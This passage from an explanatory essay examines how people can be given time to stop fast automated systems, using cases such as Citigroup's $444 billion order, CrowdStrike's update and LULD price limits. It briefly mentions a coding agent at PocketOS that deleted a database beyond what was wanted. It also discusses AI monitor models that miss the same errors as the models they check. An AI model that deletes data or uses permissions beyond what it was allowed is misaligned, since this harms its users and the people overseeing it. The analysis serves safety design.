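The test is only approximate, because people may pay less attention to a slower machine and nobody can slow a falling aircraft. It is useful for separating accidents in which people were already responding from those in which they would not have used extra time.

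### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, reconstructs what happened almost minute by minute. The trader typed 58 million in the quantity box instead of the value box, creating an order for 58 million units of a share index, each worth about $7,684.

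The trader then checked a field that normally multiplies the quantity by the index price. That morning the price data were unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked right to someone expecting to sell $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

Next, a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and they removed $248 billion of the order. The rest were soft warnings, which the trader dismissed all at once. One of these should have shown the total value but couldn't because the price data was missing. A final window showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

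At 8:56:40 a program began selling the shares in small pieces spread over the rest of the day. Within six seconds, the program had generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A team covering for colleagues on leave received the alerts but did not raise the alarm. As the market fell, the team phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4 per cent below its previous close.

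At 9:07 the trader saw a large and growing bet against European shares on a screen that showed the desk's overall risk. He or she found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9:10:30. The program had sold $1.4 billion of shares by then, and Citigroup lost $48 million. Another monitoring team, whose software had filtered out nearly all the alerts, emailed its colleagues about the problem at 9:31.

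People and software both contributed to this accident. The trader typed the number in the wrong box and dismissed the warnings, but the software had displayed a false reassurance and buried its warnings in a long list. The program sold the shares exactly as instructed, and the people responsible for watching it missed the alerts.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, also investigated. Its *Final Notice* (2024) calls the trader's mistake the immediate cause, but says that a hard block on an order's total value would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a block since 2013. For nine years, nobody added it to the London version of the same software, although every copy could have been fixed at once. Citigroup added the block 11 days after the accident.

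The slow-down test gives a mixed result here. The program sold shares for nearly 14 minutes, and more than ten passed before the trader noticed anything. At a tenth of the speed, it would have sold about $140 million of shares in the same time, and prices would have fallen less. But the trader noticed because the figure on the risk screen was so far from the expected one. Slower selling would have produced a smaller discrepancy, which might have gone unnoticed for much longer, and the program could have kept selling for the rest of the day.

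### Is speed the right explanation?

People also make errors too quickly for others to stop them. A surprised driver needs the same time to react whether software or a person brakes the car in front. For a single act, the chance of preventing harm depends much more on how soon the harm occurs than on whether a person or software acted.

Machines differ more from people in how they repeat errors. A driver who hits another car usually stops, but Knight's router kept trading. The SEC found that another part of Knight's system had registered that the orders were complete, but this information never reached the router. People in an office can also repeat an error for years if their instructions are wrong.

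Speed also prevents accidents, which a comparison based only on failures leaves out. Waymo's low crash rate is one example, although fast reactions probably explain only part of it. Elish, who criticises how people assign blame in aviation, accepts that automation has made flying significantly safer.

Citigroup's accident is also evidence for this objection. Automatic controls blocked or suspended about $418 billion of the $444 billion order, or 94 per cent, while people took more than ten minutes to notice a problem. Without those controls, the program would probably have sold far more. Fast safeguards can therefore make a fast program safer, and the gap between machine speed and human speed matters most where there are no such safeguards.

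Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, gave speed a smaller role. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he used Three Mile Island to argue that some systems will have serious accidents whatever their operators do. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, with no slack between the parts, so a failure in one immediately affects the next. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because he thought they were inevitable in the long run, even if rare.

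More time may not be enough for people to notice and correct errors in a complex system. The control room at Three Mile Island had some 2,000 alarms, and its operators could not tell which instruments to trust. Large programs are complex too. Scharre cites estimates that software contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines on average, which rigorous testing can reduce to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at the lower rates, a program with 20 million lines, like the F-35 fighter's, would contain between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Most would probably never matter, but testers can't try every combination of circumstances to find out which ones do.

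Safeguards can add complexity. UNIDIR notes that a backup is another part that can fail or interact with other parts, and that people may take more risks when they know it is there. At Citigroup, the large number of warnings made them easier to dismiss.

Perrow's theory overlaps with the argument about speed, because tight coupling often leaves people too little time to step in. But complexity explains Three Mile Island better than speed does, since the operators had hours and still misunderstood the plant. It explains less about the deletion at PocketOS, which was caused by one ordinary command. Neither complexity nor speed accounts well for Robodebt, in which a simple rule kept producing unlawful debts for years after critics had explained what was wrong with it.

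Perrow's critics, known as high reliability theorists, argue that an organisation can run dangerous technology with very few accidents if it trains constantly, has backups and stays preoccupied with what might go wrong. The dispute is hard to settle because a long record without an accident does not disprove the claim that one will eventually happen.

Citigroup's error partly supports both sides. Missing price data, an unavailable spreadsheet tool and staff absences coincided that morning, much as Perrow would expect. But a single limit, already in use in New York, would have prevented the accident, which makes it look less inevitable than his theory suggests.

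### Who gets the blame?

When a fast system fails, its operator may have had only seconds to prevent the harm, yet is also the easiest person to blame. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" and compares it to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation.

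Less than two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the Los Angeles Times reported on its front page that officials blamed it mainly on human error. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The operators did make the accident worse, but other people had designed their instruments and left valves closed.

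Rules about response time can produce the same result. Elish notes that an autopilot counts as working correctly under US certification standards if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If that time is too short in practice, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially fail. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS within four seconds carried a similar risk.

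After the Tempe crash, the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the car's operator. Prosecutors later charged her but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Her case fits Elish's idea only in part, because an attentive driver could probably have stopped in time. But blaming her alone leaves out Uber's decisions to rely on one person's constant attention and to disable the car's own emergency braking.

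The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide, and everything they could see agreed with the computer. UNIDIR warns that pairing people with autonomous weapons could turn operators and designers into "designated scapegoats" for systems they cannot reasonably understand. Before blaming an operator, an investigator should therefore compare the time that person had with the time people normally need to notice and diagnose such a fault.

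Elish thinks blame is most likely to be misplaced when news coverage immediately follows an accident. By the time newspapers reported the Therac-25 overdoses, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the New York Times attributed them to a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. That wording can also mislead, because people wrote, tested and sold the software. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who had earlier argued that blaming the computer is one of the main barriers to holding anyone accountable.

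The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. The trader had a few minutes to catch the mistake, but the PRA had been warning the bank about its trading controls since 2018.

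## How can people be given enough time to respond?

A fine for poor trading controls comes after the money has been lost. Engineers and regulators also try several ways of giving people a better chance to stop a fault while it is still doing harm.

Suppose N copies of a system share a fault, each copy does harm at a rate v, and people need a time r to stop them all. The harm is Nvr, unless it reaches a fixed limit L first. If people can later undo a share u of it, the lasting harm is (1 − u) times the smaller of Nvr and L. Safeguards can therefore reduce lasting harm by slowing the action (v), capping the loss (L), making more of the harm reversible (u), letting fewer copies share a fault (N) or helping people respond sooner (r). Real harm rarely grows this evenly, and the quantities affect one another, since people may take longer to notice a slower fault.

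### Slowing the action

The simplest measure is a rate limit. If the developer's coding agent had been able to delete only 100 files a minute, the alleged deletion of 55,550 files would have taken more than nine hours instead of 103 seconds. But the 7,300 deletions the developer wanted would have taken 73 minutes.

Share prices in the United States have had a kind of rate limit since the Flash Crash. At first, exchanges paused trading in any stock whose price moved too far. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee preferred price limits because trading could return to normal as soon as willing buyers appeared. The committee thought Chicago's five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

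The resulting rule, limit up–limit down (LULD), began operating in 2013. According to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), computers average a stock's trades over the previous five minutes and set a band around that price. For most large companies the band is 5 per cent either way, so a $25 share can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the best offer to sell falls to the lower limit, or the best offer to buy rises to the upper one, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders at that limit. Otherwise the exchange pauses trading in the stock for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five, according to the LULD Plan's website. The band moves with the average, so a share can still lose half its value over a day, but not within seconds.

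In 2025 stocks reached a price limit 97,195 times, and 10,763 trading pauses followed, about 43 per trading day. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) cites earlier data showing that over 90 per cent of limit episodes ended within five seconds. That is too short for a person to work out what happened, so the limits mostly give other orders time to arrive, and people have to deal with the longer disturbances.

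Narrow limits can also stop a price from reflecting real news. When the exchanges proposed halving the width of the price bands in the first 15 minutes of trading, their analysis suggested that stocks might reach a limit four times as often. The SEC approved the change anyway, noting the exchanges' argument that traders would adjust their quotes. Pauses can cause problems too. After some stocks paused repeatedly on 24 August 2015, the exchanges changed the rules so that trading resumes only after an auction has set a new price.

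Overnight trading needs a different design because fewer people take part. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved fixed price limits of 20 per cent between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., due to start on 6 December 2026. Reaching a limit does not pause trading, but an exchange may halt the stock, which then stays closed until the overnight session ends. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges concede that the limits may slow the market's response to news, but consider this worth accepting for protection from wildly wrong prices.

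Researchers disagree about whether pauses calm a market. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that prices on Nasdaq became more informative during a pause, but that volatility rose afterwards and trading became harder. *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) found that in Tokyo volatility fell after pauses and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Tokyo sets its triggers in yen, so the same percentage move can pause trading in one share but not in another with a different price. This let Kasahara and Yamada separate the effect of a pause from the effect of the turbulence that caused it.

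Kasahara and Yamada rightly point out that the Nasdaq study compared periods before and after the rule began, when much else about the market may have changed. But most Tokyo pauses happen at the morning opening and can end as soon as balancing orders arrive, so findings about them may not apply to a fixed five-minute pause at midday. The benefit was also smaller for volatile shares that had been falling, particularly when the whole market was falling.

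In 2016 a new US exchange, IEX, began delaying orders by 350 microseconds by sending them through a 38-mile coil of optical fibre. The delay reduces the advantage of the fastest programs but is too short for people to intervene, since an alert person needs about 660 times as long to press a button. Johnson (2017) warned in *To slow, or not to slow?* that nobody knew how the delay would affect the wider market. He described half a second of trading in which batches of late price reports came just before sudden price movements, apparently because some programs mistook the late reports for a burst of activity.

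### The rush before a halt

An announced halt gives people a reason to act before it begins. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled how investors behave as the market nears that threshold. In their model, investors who fear being stuck with their shares sell early, which pushes the price closer to the threshold and frightens others. Economists call this the magnet effect. The researchers also examined trading records for E-Mini S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and found that volatility and trading increased as the threshold came nearer.

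China's experience is the usual warning about stock market circuit breakers. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey describes how a rule with a 5 per cent threshold halted trading on two of the first four days it was in force in January 2016, and the authorities then abolished it. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Kim, Suardi and Zhao concluded that the halts delayed price discovery and contributed to volatility.

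Other studies found no rush to trade before a halt. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed as they approached. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, whose members run such halts, found similar restraint before the four American halts of March 2020, according to Markets Media. A market that has fallen nearly 7 per cent would be volatile under any rule, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern in the E-Mini data comes from the threshold. The danger of a rush is probably greatest when a halt is long and ordinary price movements can trigger it. Chen therefore recommends wider thresholds in more volatile markets.

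### Capping the loss

A loss limit can take effect before anyone notices a fault. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have systems that reject any order that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The systems must also be designed to reject apparent duplicates and orders with an abnormal price or size. The broker must control the financial limits itself and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

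Knight Capital was the first firm punished under the rule and paid a $12 million penalty. According to the SEC (2013), Knight had not linked its limits to its orders and had no check that compared the orders leaving its router with those coming in. Even a crude comparison would have caught the router turning 212 customer orders into millions. In its annual review, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering how the router might fail.

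A limit also has to be low enough to stop errors. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokers' self-regulatory body, FINRA, lists firms' recurring mistakes. Some set unreasonable limits or exclude certain types of order, and others raise a limit for one day and never lower it. FINRA also recommends a second source of price data in case the first fails, which might have helped Citigroup's trader in 2022.

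The best evidence for caps comes from individual accidents such as Citigroup's, where hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the mistaken order. Their main drawback is that they also reject legitimate orders, most often on busy days when customers want to trade more than usual, which gives firms a reason to raise the caps.

### Making actions reversible

Delaying deletion, as Railway now does for 48 hours, lets people cancel an act that would otherwise be irreversible. The delay must be longer than people take to notice the error. If an agent deletes a database at five on a Friday afternoon, the 48 hours end at five on Sunday, before most offices reopen. A week's delay would cost more in storage but would cover weekends and most public holidays.

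Backups also give people time to correct an error, provided someone has tested them. On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, started a deletion on the wrong database server. The engineer stopped it within a second or two, but only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes remained. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the regular backups had been failing because of mismatched software versions, and a mail setting had blocked the emails reporting the failures. The company recovered most of the data from a copy the engineer had happened to make six hours earlier.

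Testing a backup means restoring it to a spare machine and checking that the data are usable. The backup also has to be out of reach of anything that might delete the original, unlike the backups PocketOS could see. These precautions take money and staff time, and keeping deleted data can conflict with a customer's wish to have personal information erased. Some actions, such as sending a confidential email to the wrong person, cannot be undone.

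### Exposing fewer copies

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a new configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software. The file made the software try to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. This works out to an average of about 109,000 computers for each minute before CrowdStrike withdrew the file.

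Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that had not yet received it. Many of the others crashed every time they restarted, so they could not stay online long enough to download a corrected version, and staff had to delete the file by hand. About 99 per cent of the affected software was back online after ten days.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It sent files like this one to everyone at once to counter new attacks quickly. If the company had sent the file to 1 per cent of those 8.5 million computers and waited an hour, it could have limited the crashes to about 85,000. After the accident, it introduced staged release for these files as well.

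Staged release works best for faults that appear quickly and obviously, such as crashes. A letter demanding a wrongly calculated debt looks like any other, so the error could pass through every stage unnoticed. Staged release also leaves the last group unprotected for longer, which matters if attackers are already using the weakness that an update repairs. Someone has to receive an update first, so a company can start with its own computers and should probably leave hospitals until later.

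### Deciding in advance what may happen fast

People can also decide before the machine starts which actions it may take at full speed, which must wait for approval, and which it cannot take at all. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) sorts tasks by risk, so that AI can handle data entry alone, people supervise its work on content moderation, and people make the final decision when it assists with surgery.

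Risk alone is a poor guide, however. Emergency braking is a high-risk action, but a car that waited for a person to approve it would be useless. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses five criteria: how serious the consequences are, whether people can reverse the action, how urgent it is, how easily someone can verify it, and how exposed it is to attackers. Two of them are enough for a rough set of rules:

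| | A person has time to decide | A person does not have time |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible action** | The machine may act, and people check a sample later | The machine acts at once, and a person reviews the action soon afterwards |
| **Irreversible action** | The machine waits for approval | The machine acts only in conditions that people have tested and authorised, and otherwise cannot act |

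A security program might disconnect an infected laptop immediately, since its owner can reconnect it, but wait for permission to erase the disk. Whether an action is safe to take without permission depends on the setting. A monitor beside a hospital bed is also easy to reconnect, but the patient may come to harm before someone does so. Many small reversible actions can also add up to harm that nobody can undo, so the rules need to limit how many actions a program can take without permission.

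The restriction should be built into the machine's permissions so that it doesn't depend on the machine obeying an instruction. At PocketOS, this would have meant a token without the power to delete, rather than an instruction to the agent not to delete anything.

Ghanem presents his central claims as hypotheses that still need testing, but he does cite a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which AI systems worked on software without human help. The systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68 per cent of those. This supports letting machines search at full speed. It gives less support for letting them install repairs unchecked, since they had no accepted repair for about a third of the flaws they found. Limits set in advance will sometimes forbid the right action, because nobody can foresee every situation.

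### Automatic stops

A monitor that halts a system automatically doesn't have to wait for a person, but it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it checks a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful. If it catches all ten but also stops one in every thousand harmless actions, it will make about 1,000 false stops a day, or 100 for each correct one. Staff are then tempted to switch it off or make it slower to act. Uber's one-second delay before braking was a response to false stops.

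The monitor may also share the fault it is supposed to catch. CrowdStrike's program for checking files before release passed the faulty file because the program was also written on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values.

Ghanem shows why such coincidences matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tasks are hard. An AI model makes errors in half of the hard tasks and none of the others, 50 in total. A second model checks the work and misses 80 per cent of errors in hard tasks but none elsewhere, so its average miss rate across all tasks is 8 per cent. If the two models failed independently, about four of the 50 errors would get through. In fact 40 do, because both models do badly on the same tasks.

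Ghanem proposes measuring this ratio (ten here) by comparing how often a checker misses the first system's errors with how often it misses errors planted independently. He argues that models trained on similar data will tend to miss the same errors, although nobody has measured this across building, defending and testing software together. A simpler check of a different kind, such as counting orders in and out, is less likely to fail in the same way.

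Stopping can cause harm. On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had knocked into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over, as its designers intended after some collisions, and dragged her about six metres. An inquiry that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2024) found that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Designers therefore have to decide what counts as a safe state in each situation, and the machine has to detect which situation it is in.

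### Helping outsiders see what comes next

A machine can give people outside the system, who have no stop button, earlier notice of what it is about to do. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa (2013) call motion legible if it lets someone who does not know the robot's goal infer it early. They distinguish this from predictable motion, which matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect.

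A robot hand might be reaching for one of two cups that stand 40 centimetres apart, one metre away. If it moves straight towards the right-hand cup, it is only 10 centimetres right of centre halfway there. An observer assumes that the robot prefers short routes, so a cup seems a less likely target the longer the detour the hand would be making to reach it. If every extra 10 centimetres of detour makes a cup 7.4 times less likely, the observer is about 81 per cent sure at the halfway point that the hand is going to the right-hand cup. If the hand swings out to 30 centimetres right of centre by then, the observer is 98 per cent sure, and the path is only 7 per cent longer.

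In the experiment, people watched videos of a reaching movement and stopped them once they felt sure of the goal. Their scores, which rewarded early and correct answers, were higher when the movement was legible. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan and colleagues had people prepare drinks alongside a real robot and found that they worked together more smoothly when its motion was legible than when it was merely predictable. But Dragan and Srinivasa found in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013) that if a robot exaggerated its motion by swinging out too far, people began to doubt that it was heading for either object.

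A car can make its intentions clear by braking early for a pedestrian. Engineers have also tried lights and displays that show when the car is giving way. Koen de Clercq and colleagues (2019) tested several in *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles*. In virtual reality, 28 people held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross, and they felt safe for more of the time when a yielding car had a display.

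Feeling safe helps pedestrians only if the display is right. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2022), Anees Ahamed Kaleefathullah and colleagues had 60 people each attempt 50 crossings in a simulator. In two of the 50, the display lit up but the car did not yield. The first time this happened, 35 per cent stepped into the road. A display can therefore draw attention away from the car's speed, which is a more reliable sign. It also cannot warn of an error the car has not detected, so nothing would have prompted Uber's software to signal to Elaine Herzberg.

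### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much
- interpret its output correctly
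- ignore, override or reverse that output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

An amending law has postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and welfare benefits, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

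Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum response time. It requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which leaves companies to work out how many seconds or minutes a person needs. A stop button that nobody could press in time would seem to fail the requirement for effective oversight, but regulators and courts have yet to test this. The Act also covers few of the fastest systems. It does not apply to military AI, leaves the detailed rules for cars to vehicle legislation, and omits share trading from its list of high-risk uses. Welfare decisions are on the list, but the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a simple averaging formula like Robodebt's might fall outside it.

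### When waiting does more harm

Giving people more time to respond can lead to deaths if the machine was right. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2017) compared American cars with and without crash-prevention systems. Systems that only warned the driver reduced rear-end collisions with the car ahead by 27 per cent, while those that also braked automatically reduced them by 50 per cent. The cars and their owners may have differed in other ways, but automatic braking saves the time a driver takes to react to a warning.

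Whether to delay an automated action depends on four quantities: the chance p that the action is wrong, the chance q that a person catches the error during the delay, the harm H the error would do, and the cost C of delaying a correct action. The delay is worthwhile if pqH is greater than (1 − p)C. Suppose one deletion in 10,000 is a mistake costing $50,000, and people catch 80 per cent of mistakes within a week. A week's delay then saves an average of $4 per deletion, so it is worthwhile if the extra storage costs less than that.

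For emergency braking, C may be someone's life, and q is close to zero because a driver can hardly judge the situation in a fraction of a second. A delay too short for people to respond adds danger and gives them no more control. Better sensors and fewer false alarms would do more good, because they reduce p without delaying the braking.
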